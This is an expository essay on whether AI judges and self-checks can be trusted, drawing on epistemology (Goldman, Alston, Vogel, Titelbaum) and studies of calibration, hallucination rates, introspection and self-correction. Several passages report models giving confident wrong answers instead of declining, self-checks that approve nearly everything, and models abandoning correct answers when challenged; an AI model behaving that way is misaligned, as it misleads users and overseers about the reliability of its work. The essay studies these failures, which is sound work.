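When two judges disagree, the user resembles Goldman's novice faced with two experts. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the novice can either try to settle the question alone or assess the experts, and settling it alone is extremely unpromising because the experts have training the novice lacks. Users of AI judges can sometimes settle the question easily by running the program or checking the Sudoku grid. For other cases, Goldman lists five kinds of evidence about experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, ratings and credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

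A novice often can't assess an expert's premises, but can notice that one of two experts answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman accepts this as an indirect sign of expertise. He warns that quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, since well-coached witnesses give them too. Language models are fluent whether they are right or wrong, so their fluency is almost no evidence that they are right.

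The agreement of others counts only if they could have disagreed. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. If judges X and Y both pass an answer, the strength of the evidence is the product of two ratios:

[P(X passes | correct) / P(X passes | incorrect)] × [P(Y passes | X passes, correct) / P(Y passes | X passes, incorrect)]

Suppose X passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, so its ratio is 3. If half of all answers are correct, a pass from X raises the probability of correctness to 75%. If Y is equally good and its errors are independent, a pass from both gives a product of 9 and a probability of 90%. If Y always copies X, the second ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 75%. The same is true if Y matches X's verdict only 80% of the time, provided it does so equally often for correct and incorrect answers, and adding a hundred judges like Y would not change the probability.

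On interests, Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Developers who publish accuracy figures for their own judges have a similar interest in the result.

Goldman suggests that track records may be the novice's best evidence, although novices can rarely get them. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right, but someone using two AI judges can often test both on, say, fifty old cases whose answers are now known.

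### Instrument or witness

Some philosophers doubt that a model judges anything. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning, the kind of calculation that computers excel at, from judgement. For Smith, judgement requires a commitment to getting the world right and responsibility for what follows. On this view, a teacher who writes "correct" has made a claim and can be asked to defend it, while a model that outputs the same word has only produced text that people use as a verdict.

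Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that scholars still dispute whether AI systems have justified beliefs, but don't think reliance must wait for an answer. They take the reliabilist view that a system's outputs can be justified if it reliably tracks the truth, even if it has no understanding of truth. Smith could accept part of this, since a thermometer doesn't judge the temperature and people reasonably rely on it. The difference between judging and reliably tracking the truth matters most when something unexpected happens. A teacher who cares whether the marks are right may notice that the official solution is wrong and stop marking. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, falsified solutions misled the models, though the prompt had told them to mark against the solution. An evaluator can measure failures like this without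 deciding whether models judge.

Whether people treat a judge as an instrument or as a witness affects whether they need evidence of its reliability before trusting it. The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that people are entitled to accept what others tell them unless they have a stronger reason not to. If that principle covered AI judges, a user would have some reason to believe a verdict even from a judge with no track record. The principle doesn't extend to instruments, which need to be checked first. Someone who found an unmarked thermometer, for example, would normally compare it with another before relying on it.

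Burge's principle of default trust fits AI judges badly. Goldman suggests that children may learn from experience to trust speakers, because the people around them mostly talk about things they can see. He adds that this trust can vanish at once, for example if someone describing the passing traffic turns out to be wearing a blindfold. An AI judge usually returns a verdict on whatever answer it receives, even when it can't tell whether the answer is right. Users therefore have no comparable experience to support trusting it by default.

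The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* reports a similar proposal to treat simulations as scientific instruments. The comparison has limits, because a thermometer measures one quantity, while a single model may mark proofs, essays and medical advice, so its users have to calibrate it separately for each task. Some questions people ask about witnesses remain useful, such as whether two of them share a source. Cross-examination is less certain to help, because a model's stated reasons are useful only if they produced its verdict.

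An instrument also can't be held responsible for its readings. If a student loses a university place because of a wrong verdict, the school that chose the AI judge is responsible. The school can't defend itself by saying that the judge gave the right verdict 90% of the time in testing unless it had checked that the student's work was like the work used in testing.

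## The charge that self-judgement is circular

Critics of self-judgement say that a model can no more check its own answers than Mr. Truetemp could check his hunches against themselves. Their charge goes like this:

1. In self-judgement, the same model produces the answer and the verdict on it.
2. A user has reason to believe the verdict only if the user already has reason to trust the model.
3. Whether to trust the model is what the check was meant to settle.
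4. An argument that takes its own conclusion for granted can't support that conclusion.
5. So the verdict supports nothing.

Premise 3 is ambiguous, because a user may want to know whether one answer is correct or whether the model is reliable in general. The charge therefore contains both the claim that a model's check of its own answer is no evidence about that answer and the claim that a model can't establish its own reliability.

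A calculation casts doubt on the claim about single answers. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and its self-check passes 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the check passes 630 correct ones and 120 incorrect ones, so a pass raises the probability that an answer is correct from 70% to 84%. A rejection lowers it to 28%. The calculation doesn't assume that the answer is correct, but someone had to measure the three percentages with an answer key, because the model's own verdicts can't supply them.

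### Epistemic circularity

An argument is logically circular if its conclusion is also one of its premises. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, describes a less obvious kind, in which the conclusion isn't a premise but a person has to rely on it to obtain the premises.

His example is an argument that sense perception is reliable. Someone collects a large sample of beliefs that people formed through their senses, checks whether each one was true, and finds that 97% were. One of the beliefs might be that there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. To confirm that there was one, somebody had to look. Even if a camera had recorded it, somebody would have to look at the photograph. A developer would be arguing in the same way if they had a model mark 1,000 of its own answers and reported an accuracy of 97% because it passed 970 of them.

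Alston allows that such arguments can have some value. On many theories, a person who sees a tree and has no reason to doubt her eyes is justified in believing that the tree is there, even if she has never considered whether perception is reliable. If so, she can be justified in believing each premise before she is justified in believing the conclusion, so the argument can justify it.

However, the argument can't persuade anyone who seriously doubts perception, because that person will doubt the premises too. It also can't provide what Alston calls full reflective assurance. Someone who insists on showing that every premise is justified, and then that the premises of that demonstration are justified, soon has to use the reliability of perception as a premise, which makes the argument logically circular.

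Alston's defence is little help to someone choosing a judge, because it is available to good and bad sources alike. In a later book, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes, he admits that it works equally well for crystal balls. If crystal-ball gazing is reliable, its own record can show that it is. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared this kind of argument to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him.

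### The fuel gauge

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel published the best-known example in 2000. A driver called Roxanne has an accurate fuel gauge but no evidence about whether it is accurate. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out her reasoning on a typical day:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full. (She believes this because of the gauge.)
3. So the gauge is right this time.

Roxanne does this on many days, with various readings, and concludes that the gauge is reliable. Vogel calls this procedure bootstrapping and uses the example to challenge reliabilism. Since the gauge is in fact reliable, reliabilism implies that Roxanne is justified at every step, including her conclusion, which seems absurd. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) replies that reliabilists can block the argument by placing modest restrictions on such reasoning.

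The fault remains even when Roxanne doesn't generalise from many cases. In one of Titelbaum's variations, she knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, so a single glance would "prove" that it is always right.

Titelbaum argues that bootstrapping is a problem because it allows a "no-lose investigation". The investigator starts without justification for a claim, but knows that the investigation can't count against the claim and will justify it if it is true. In his illustration, a king wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully, or to invent convincing ones if he has had none. The king will hear much the same stories either way, so they shouldn't convince him.

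Roxanne's matches are uninformative for the same reason. Her beliefs about the tank come from the gauge, so a broken gauge would match them every time, just as an accurate one does. If she checked the gauge against a dipstick, the result would depend on whether the gauge was accurate. A gauge that is right half the time has a 1 in 32 chance of matching the dipstick on five independent occasions, while an accurate one is certain to match.

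Weatherson, in *Easy Knowledge and Other Epistemic Virtues*, objects that a test can give knowledge even if it can only come out one way. If a logician's program searches for a proof of a statement and finds one, she learns that the statement is a theorem, although a failed search would not have shown that it isn't. But the program finds a proof only if there is one, whereas Roxanne's procedure would report a match whatever the state of the gauge.

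But a source's own output can sometimes show that it is unreliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a suggestion by Goldman that randomly unreliable vision would produce many inconsistent beliefs, so a person who had it wouldn't conclude that it was reliable. Similarly, suppose a model answers a set of questions twice, and each question has only one right answer. If the two answers differ on 30% of the questions, at least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so we know without an answer key that at least 15% of all the answers are wrong. If the two answers always match, however, the model may be always right or consistently wrong.

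### Easy knowledge

In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects many theories besides reliabilism. In *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, McBride (2017) discusses Cohen's example of a son who wants a red table and worries that the one in the shop is a white table under red lights. The father reasons that the table looks red, so it is red, so it isn't a white table under red lights. This seems too easy, because a white table under red lights would look red too. According to Cohen, a theory permits such easy knowledge if it lets people learn from a source before they know it is reliable.

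A theory could require people to know that a source is reliable before they can gain knowledge from it. That would rule out the father's and Roxanne's reasoning, but it would also lead to scepticism about everything. To know that perception is reliable, a person would need another source, which they would also have to know was reliable, and so on until no sources were left. The encyclopedia's article finds no completely satisfactory way to avoid both scepticism and easy knowledge.

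People therefore can't certify their own faculties without circularity either, and defenders of self-judgement can use this against the charge. A person gains something by adding up a bill a second time, so circularity doesn't make every self-check worthless. This is a good reply to the claim that a self-check is no evidence about an answer.

It does less to help a model establish its own reliability. Alston calls a source basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to draw on that source. Perception is probably basic for people, but a model's verdicts aren't basic for its users, who can check them by running the program or consulting an answer key. These checks rely on perception, which users already trust.

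Weatherson defends easy knowledge but still considers bootstrapping a bad test. In his example, an inspector arrives to test a shop's scales a week after they passed an official inspection. A customer tells her not to bother. He argues that the scales showed 78 grams when his caviar was weighed, and everyone knows the scales are accurate, so the caviar weighed 78 grams and the scales were right. Weatherson accepts that everyone does know this. But the customer's "test" would have shown the scales to be perfect however inaccurate they were, while the inspector's weights would reveal a fault.

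### The argument that no better model can help

These arguments apply to any source that vouches for itself. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) make the stronger claim that no improvement to a language model acting as judge can remove the circularity.

Romanchuk and Bondar begin with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as databases. Some of these tools are themselves language models. An agent might query a "risk expert" tool about a task and get the reply "high risk". The agent's software records this reply as an observation, as it would record a figure from a database, although it is only another model's opinion. Romanchuk and Bondar call this semantic laundering, because a weakly supported claim gains the status of a well-supported one just by passing through a trusted interface.

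By their definition, a step adds support to a claim only if it brings in new observations or new rules of inference that someone has validated from outside, such as a mathematical derivation. They divide tools into three classes. Observers, such as sensors, report the state of the world. Computations, such as sorting, transform observations in a fixed way. Generators, such as language models, produce claims, which never count as observations, however good the model is.

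Their theorem makes three assumptions about an agent system:

1. It treats the agent's claims and the tools' outputs as interchangeable.
2. It accepts every tool's output as an observation, whatever the class of tool.
3. It decides how firmly to assert each claim, and claims generated by models can influence that decision.

Suppose an agent makes a claim, a second model endorses it, and the system records the endorsement as an observation and uses it to raise the claim's status. Romanchuk and Bondar call this justification circular because it uses one generated claim to support another. They infer that judging by language models is structurally unsound unless the system keeps the classes of tool separate, and that a stronger second model would make no difference.

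The engineering advice is sensible. In one example, a model suggests a diagnosis of pneumonia with a confidence of 0.65, and the system records it as an observation and can then state it as fact. A label marking the diagnosis as a model's opinion would prevent this.

But the theorem doesn't show that the model's opinion is worthless as evidence. A second doctor's diagnosis is the same kind of claim as the first doctor's, yet relying on it isn't circular, because a patient can trust the second doctor without assuming that the first is right. The model's verdict counts for nothing only because the definition of support ignores error rates. A judge's verdict of "incorrect" is an observation, and measured error rates can turn it into a probability that the answer is wrong, as they do for a laboratory test result. Romanchuk and Bondar would not accept this as a rule of inference, since they exclude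 random generation from validated inference, but laboratory tests make random errors too.

A pass from a better judge is also stronger evidence that an answer is correct. If the self-check in the opening calculation passed 10% of incorrect answers instead of 40%, a pass would raise the probability of correctness to 95% instead of 84%.

### Tools, documents and fresh runs

Even on Romanchuk and Bondar's definitions, a model can avoid circular self-judgement by using the right tool. If it runs a program it has written, the output is an observation. If it uses another program to check a completed Sudoku grid, the result is a computation.

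The model may still control part of the check. Suppose a customer asks for a list sorted from largest to smallest, and the model misreads the request and writes both the program and its tests to sort from smallest to largest. The program passes every test, but this shows only that it matches the model's interpretation of the request.

New information can also add support. For example, a model that dated a treaty to 1842 from memory can check its answer against a copy of the treaty. The model still has to interpret the text, and Romanchuk and Bondar warn that interpretation can break the link between a claim and the facts unless the system guarantees otherwise. A measured error rate for comparing claims with documents would be a reasonable basis for such a guarantee.

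A fresh run of the same model brings in no tool or document, so by their definition it adds nothing. *Hauptli’s Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations* summarises Wittgenstein's well-known comparison for checks of this sort. Someone tries to confirm their memory of a timetable by picturing it. Wittgenstein objects that justification has to appeal to something independent, and compares this person to someone who buys several copies of the same newspaper to confirm a headline.

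A second copy of a newspaper can show that a smudge made a 3 look like an 8, but it can't reveal a reporter's mistake, which every copy repeats. A model's errors can likewise vary from run to run or repeat every time. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly on each run, and its errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. If two independent runs agree, their answer is correct about 98% of the time (0.49 / 0.499). Now suppose the model always gets the same 70% of questions right and repeats the same mistake on each of the others. The two runs always agree, and their answer is correct only 70% of the time.

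Two earlier results fit these cases, although neither test was limited to self-judgement. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 marked fewer wrong answers as correct when it was shown its own solution from a separate run. Krumdick and colleagues found that the judges they tested tended to do worse when their own reference answers were wrong.

### Learning from independent samples

Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, make independence a formal requirement. They borrow an idea from the theory of pseudorandomness, in which a sequence is random enough for a given observer if that observer can't tell it from a truly random one. Similarly, they hold that a claim about a model's capability makes sense only relative to an evaluator, which puts questions to a source and then accepts or rejects it. The test is whether the evaluator treats the model differently from a source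 of correct answers:

distinction = |P(evaluator accepts the model) − P(evaluator accepts the correct source)|

A small distinction is a good result for the model. Murty and colleagues require the model and the evaluator to learn from independent samples of the capability. An evaluator derived from the finished model doesn't meet this requirement.

They describe such an evaluator for yes-or-no questions. It asks one question and accepts the source if the reply matches what the model would have said. Suppose the model always gives the same reply to the same question and is right 80% of the time. The evaluator then accepts the model 100% of the time and the correct source 80% of the time. The distinction is 0.20, which is the model's error rate, but nobody can calculate it without the correct answers. The evaluator would accept the model 100% of the time however accurate the model was.

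An evaluator that learned from a separate sample would not automatically accept the model. But separate samples don't guarantee independent errors, because two samples of text from the internet can contain the same misconceptions. The requirement also concerns claims about what a model can do, so it doesn't rule out checking single answers. Murty and colleagues acknowledge that self-evaluation may be useful for other purposes, such as assisting human evaluators.

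### A self-check that approves everything

Some models pass nearly every answer they write. A self-check that passed every answer would pass all the correct ones (a sensitivity of 1) and all the incorrect ones (a specificity of 0). If 70% of the answers were correct, an answer that passed would still be 70% likely to be correct, so the check would provide no evidence about the answer.

A self-check that approves every answer is useless because its verdict doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, not because it is circular. A different model or a person who approved everything would be just as useless. A self-check can therefore be evidence about an answer, and how much depends on its error rates.

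A model can't establish its own reliability, at least if it has only its own verdicts to go on. A model that approves everything would give itself a score of 100% whether it had answered 900 questions out of 1,000 correctly or nine. The same problem arises when a model rejects some of its answers. A self-reported pass rate of 95% could equally come from a model that is always right but wrongly rejects one correct answer in 20, or from a model that is always wrong and catches one error in 20. Contradictions between runs can rule out the highest levels of accuracy, but ruling out the lowest requires information from outside the model.

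A little outside information can expose a bad self-check. If an evaluator picks 20 of a model's wrong answers at random and the model marks them all as correct, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the check catches fewer than 14% of such errors.

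## What a model can tell about its own answers

A model can mark its answers correct or incorrect, and it can also give each one a probability of being right. Researchers can compare those probabilities with an answer key.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives its answers match how often those answers are correct. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a 90% probability of being correct and another 100 a 60% probability. If 90 of the first group and 60 of the second are correct, the model is calibrated. If only 75 and 50 are correct, it is overconfident by 15 and 10 percentage points. The average gap, 12.5 points, is its expected calibration error.

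Calibration alone doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a probability of 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help anyone choose which answers to check. Researchers measure how well a model's probabilities separate correct answers from incorrect ones with the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. This model has an AUC of 0.5 because all its answers tie. A model that gave all its correct answers 52% and all its incorrect ones 51% would have an AUC of 1 but poor calibration. A developer with some labelled answers can easily fix poor calibration by rescaling the probabilities, but rescaling can't fix a low AUC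 because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early study and tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, though less so when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. For open questions, the researchers had a model write an answer, then showed it that answer and asked whether it was true. They called the probability the model gave to "True" P(True). Across trivia, arithmetic, school maths, programming and a word-prediction task, P(True) was generally higher for correct answers, and larger models did better.

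The models also tended to overrate the plausibility of their own answers. A model's ratings improved when it was first shown several of its other attempts at the same question, and putting worked examples in the prompt improved calibration.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they would get a question right. Models given this training only on trivia could partly tell which maths and programming questions they would get right, but their probabilities were often far off. The probabilities rose, as they should, when the prompt included a relevant document or a useful hint.

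### Guessing instead of declining

A well-informed probability helps users only if it affects what the model does, for example by making it decline questions it would probably get wrong. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this from the company Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one:

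hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

In late 2026 the rate varied widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, lists 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. ("Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.) Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The rate can also change quickly from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The later rise to 59% may not mean much, because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the test in October.

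A low hallucination rate shows that a model is cautious, but the model may still know little. The third-lowest rate on the list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. If a small model knew the answers to 10% of the questions and guessed on 8% of the rest, it would give about seven wrong answers for every ten right ones. Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has the highest net score, 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its definition suggests, Fable gives wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. Its hallucination rate is then about 57%, but it gives fewer than two wrong answers for every ten right ones. An answer from Fable is therefore more likely to be right, but the small model is less likely to give a wrong answer to a question that neither can answer.

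The balance of right and wrong answers has improved greatly in a year. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that when the test appeared in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

Whether a model declines a question may depend on information that its words don't convey. The philosopher Eno Agolli cites two recent studies on this in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026). Kumaran and colleagues found causal evidence that models' internal representations of confidence influence whether they decline. Wang and colleagues found that the confidence that models express in words does not guide this decision, even when the penalties for errors make declining the best choice.

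### Does a model know itself better than others do?

A model could rate its answers fairly well just by recognising hard questions, which another capable model could do too. Introspection would require privileged access, meaning the model can learn something about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence couldn't.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested for privileged access by training models to predict their own replies. A typical question described a task, such as continuing a list of animals, and asked for the second letter of the model's reply. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. The researchers then trained a different model on the same facts about the first model and compared the two sets of predictions.

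Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. In another test, Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with further training that included no descriptions of the new behaviour, and the model's predictions shifted to match. Before any training in self-prediction, though, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common reply. Even after that training, they had trouble predicting features of long outputs such as stories.

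Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, offer another explanation for results like the 17-point advantage. Llama and GPT-4o learned from different data and behave differently, and this alone may be why Llama's predictions match Llama's answers better than GPT-4o's predictions do. A fairer comparison is with a very similar model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random start.

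They ran that comparison on 21 open models, using pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. For each pair, they measured a model's preference directly from the probabilities it gives to the two sentences:

preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

Song and colleagues compared the probabilities a model assigned to two sentences with its answer when asked which was better. If models have privileged access, a model's answers should match its own probabilities more closely than those of a very similar model. The study found no significant difference, and a second experiment on predicting words gave no evidence of privileged access either. Answers and probabilities agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.25, even though both usually favored the grammatical sentence.

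These results can both be right, because Song and colleagues gave their models no training in self-prediction, which Binder and colleagues had found that models needed. To settle the matter, someone would have to train a model to predict itself and compare it with a nearly identical model trained on the same facts.

Neither study tested whether models know which of their answers are correct. Kadavath and colleagues came closer by comparing two similarly capable models trained on different text. Each model was slightly better at predicting which questions it would answer correctly than which the other would. A model's low rating of its own answer can be informative to a user even if another model would have given the same rating. But if privileged access is weak or absent, a developer loses little by having a different model rate the answers, and gains if that model is more capable.

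### Looking for introspection from the inside

A model's self-report can be accurate without being introspective. For example, a model might report that it prefers quiet washing machines, and choose them, but report this only because most people prefer quiet machines. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) therefore require the report to match the behaviour, which they call faithfulness, and to arise from the process that produces the behaviour, which they call grounding.

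Researchers trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, to choose between products for 100 fictional characters. Each character had random weights for five product features. "Gregor Samsa" might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and a little about its price. The training data showed which choices were right but didn't include the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to state each character's weights.

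The model learned to choose well long before it could report how it was choosing. Early in training, the weights implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but only at about 0.25 with the weights it reported. Later the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Over the same period, the information about preferences moved to earlier layers of the model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this made it available to the model's existing machinery for describing things.

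That suggested a test that doesn't require reading the reports. The researchers made 32 pairs of models, each with one faithful and one unfaithful model that made similar choices. They then estimated how much each part of the added training contributed to the choices and to the reports. In faithful models, the same parts tended to contribute to both. The average similarity between the two sets of estimates was 0.34 for faithful models and 0.08 for unfaithful ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

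The test can distinguish groups of models but not individual ones. The faithful models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so if they followed a bell curve, about one faithful model in six would score below the unfaithful average. The experiment also used very simple preferences and did not involve correctness. A similar test for self-judgement would have to show that the states that caused a model to rate an answer low are the same ones that made the answer unreliable.

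Lindsey's experiments, which Agolli also summarises, test introspection more directly. Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into models' internal states and asked the models about those states. Under the best conditions, the most capable models succeeded in about 20% of trials.

### Errors that show up inside the model

A model's internal states can contain information about its mistakes that its self-assessment doesn't convey. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) compared several ways to detect wrong answers from four small open models. They asked the model for P(True), as Kadavath and colleagues had done, used the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, and trained a probe on the model's internal states.

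The results depended on which token the researchers examined. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. The table shows each method's AUC for Mistral 7B Instruct when they focused on such tokens. Winobias tests how models interpret pronouns.

| Method | Trivia | Winobias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
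| Lowest token probability | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe on internal states | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

On Winobias, the model's own assessment was worse than chance, while the probe was nearly as accurate as on any other task. Some information about whether the answer would be correct was present before the model began to write it. On the trivia questions, a probe on the model's internal states at the end of the question scored 0.76, at least as high as the model's assessment of its finished answer.

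The probe had the advantage of learning from marked examples, as in the study of news summaries by Haldar and colleagues. When Orgad and colleagues moved a probe to a task that required a different skill, it generally did no better than methods based on token probabilities. The models' states may therefore hold several task-specific signs of error and no general one. A developer can't rely on a probe trained on trivia to judge proofs.

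The study also found that a model's internal states sometimes favoured the correct answer even when the model consistently wrote a wrong one. In such cases, better self-assessment could improve the answer as well as flag the error.

### Correcting answers without help

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models of the time often failed to improve their answers by reviewing their own reasoning, and sometimes made them worse. Reviewing and revising should improve a model's answers if it can reliably recognise its own errors. The paper studied "intrinsic" self-correction, in which the model gets no feedback from tests, tools or people. According to Agolli's summary, the models changed correct answers into incorrect ones more often than the reverse.

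A review can lower a model's accuracy even if it corrects a larger share of the wrong answers than it spoils of the right ones. Suppose it corrects 25% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. A model that starts at 50% accuracy improves to 57.5%. One that starts at 80% gains 5 points from corrections, loses 8 from spoiled answers and ends at 77%. The more accurate the model is at the start, the fewer right answers a review can spoil and still help. With these rates, it helps only if the model starts below about 71%.

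The wording of the request may affect both rates. Agolli cites studies in which models abandoned correct answers when a user challenged them. Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to contrary advice, but became more confident in an earlier answer when shown that it was their own.

Newer reasoning models do much of their checking before they answer. They reason at length in writing, and training rewards reasoning that ends in a correct answer, which makes useful habits more common, such as testing a result or trying a second method. These models still get no outside feedback when they review an answer, but they got a lot of it in training, so the old result is a poor guide to how well they correct their reasoning. In TASTE, for example, more reasoning effort made Claude Fable 5 more accurate, although it was judging another model's proposals.

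More reasoning helps less when a model lacks a fact. It can reveal an arithmetic mistake, because the model can redo the sum, but it can't supply the date of a treaty the model never learned. A model that doesn't know the date should decline to answer. Reasoning gives it more opportunity to notice that it doesn't know, but doesn't guarantee that it will decline. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-5.6 Sol's hallucination rate of 92% at maximum effort.

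### When the self-assessment contradicts the conclusion

Sometimes a model gives an answer but also judges that its reasoning was probably unsound, and developers have to decide what to do with the answer. Agolli argues against the obvious rule, which is to discard it, and calls this rule the veto.

In Agolli's main example, an AI agent examines a software library and concludes through sound reasoning that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually flawed. The evaluator can't identify a mistake, and its warning is wrong in this case, but the agent has no way to tell.

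The library's code is first-order evidence, because it bears directly on whether the function is safe. The warning is higher-order evidence, because it bears on whether the agent's reasoning about the code was sound. If the agent accepts the warning and still believes its conclusion, it believes something that it judges itself unjustified in believing. Philosophers call this state epistemic akrasia. Many of them think it is always irrational, but that doesn't settle whether the agent should give up the conclusion or the judgement about it. There are three main positions:

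- On defeat views, the warning removes the justification that the code provided, so the agent should give up its conclusion.
- On the right-reason view, which Titelbaum defends, nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires. Since the agent's reasoning was in fact sound, it should keep the conclusion and reject the judgement that it isn't justified.
- On level-splitting views, which Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Weatherson have defended, the code can still justify the conclusion while the warning justifies the judgement that the conclusion is unjustified. The agent can then rationally hold both.

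Defenders of defeat have a strong objection to level-splitting. An agent that keeps its conclusion could reason that because the function is exploitable, the evidence against its reasoning must be misleading. It could dismiss every warning this way, much as Roxanne "confirmed" that her fuel gauge was accurate by reading the gauge itself. The right-reason view also has a practical weakness. Its advice is right for an agent whose reasoning was sound, but an agent with a hidden mistake would think the advice applied to it too.

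Lasonen-Aarnio defends yielding on grounds that don't depend on who wins this argument. She accepts that a person who keeps a belief despite a misleading warning may be justified, but says such a person shows a bad disposition. Since credible warnings are usually right, people who habitually yield to them do better than people who habitually ignore them. Yielding only to accurate warnings would be better still, but she thinks humans normally can't do this, because they would have to be sensitive to mistakes they had failed to notice.

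Agolli replies that an AI agent might have this sensitivity. The work by Orgad and colleagues suggests that a model can contain information about its errors that its self-assessment doesn't use. If that information also influences which conclusions the model keeps, the model could resist a warning for good reason and still judge itself unjustified.

### A thousand warnings

Agolli considers an agent that has reached 1,000 conclusions and received a warning about each. The warnings are right nine times in ten, so 900 of the conclusions rest on faulty reasoning and 100 are well founded. The agent gains a point for keeping a well-founded conclusion, loses a point for keeping an ill-founded one, and gets nothing for giving one up.

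An agent scores 0 if it always yields and 100 − 900 = −800 if it always keeps its conclusions. Suppose an internal signal is present in 95% of the agent's well-founded cases and 5% of its ill-founded ones. If the agent keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it keeps 95 well-founded and 45 ill-founded ones and scores 95 − 45 = +50.

The signal has to be strong to overcome so many accurate warnings. Let π be the share of warned conclusions that are well founded, v the value of keeping a well-founded one and w the cost of keeping an ill-founded one. Following the signal beats always yielding only if

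P(signal | well founded) / P(signal | ill founded) > (1 − π)w / (πv)

With π = 0.1 and equal weights, the right-hand side is 9, and the agent's signal exceeds it with a ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. This result depends on the costs: if keeping an ill-founded conclusion cost three points instead of one, the threshold would be 27 and the agent would score 95 − 135 = −40, so it should yield every time.

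The agent also has a self-assessment, which can't use the signal. It relies on something else, such as a quick and fallible check of the disputed step, and approves a conclusion only if that check gives a good result. Agolli assumes these numbers:

| Internal signal | Check | Well founded | Ill founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Good | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Not good | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Good | 2 | 19 |
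| Absent | Not good | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment approves 40 well-founded conclusions and rejects 880 ill-founded ones, so it is right in 920 cases out of 1,000. But the veto changes the outcome only when the agent would keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. This happens in 101 cases (the table's second row), and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of them. The veto would lower the agent's score from 50 to 37.

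This reversal occurs because the self-assessment is wrong more often than usual when the agent resists it. The agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, and the signal usually accompanies sound reasoning. A checker's good overall record therefore doesn't show that it should make the final decision. The record is also less impressive than it looks, because 900 of the conclusions are ill founded and a self-assessment that rejected everything would be right 900 times.

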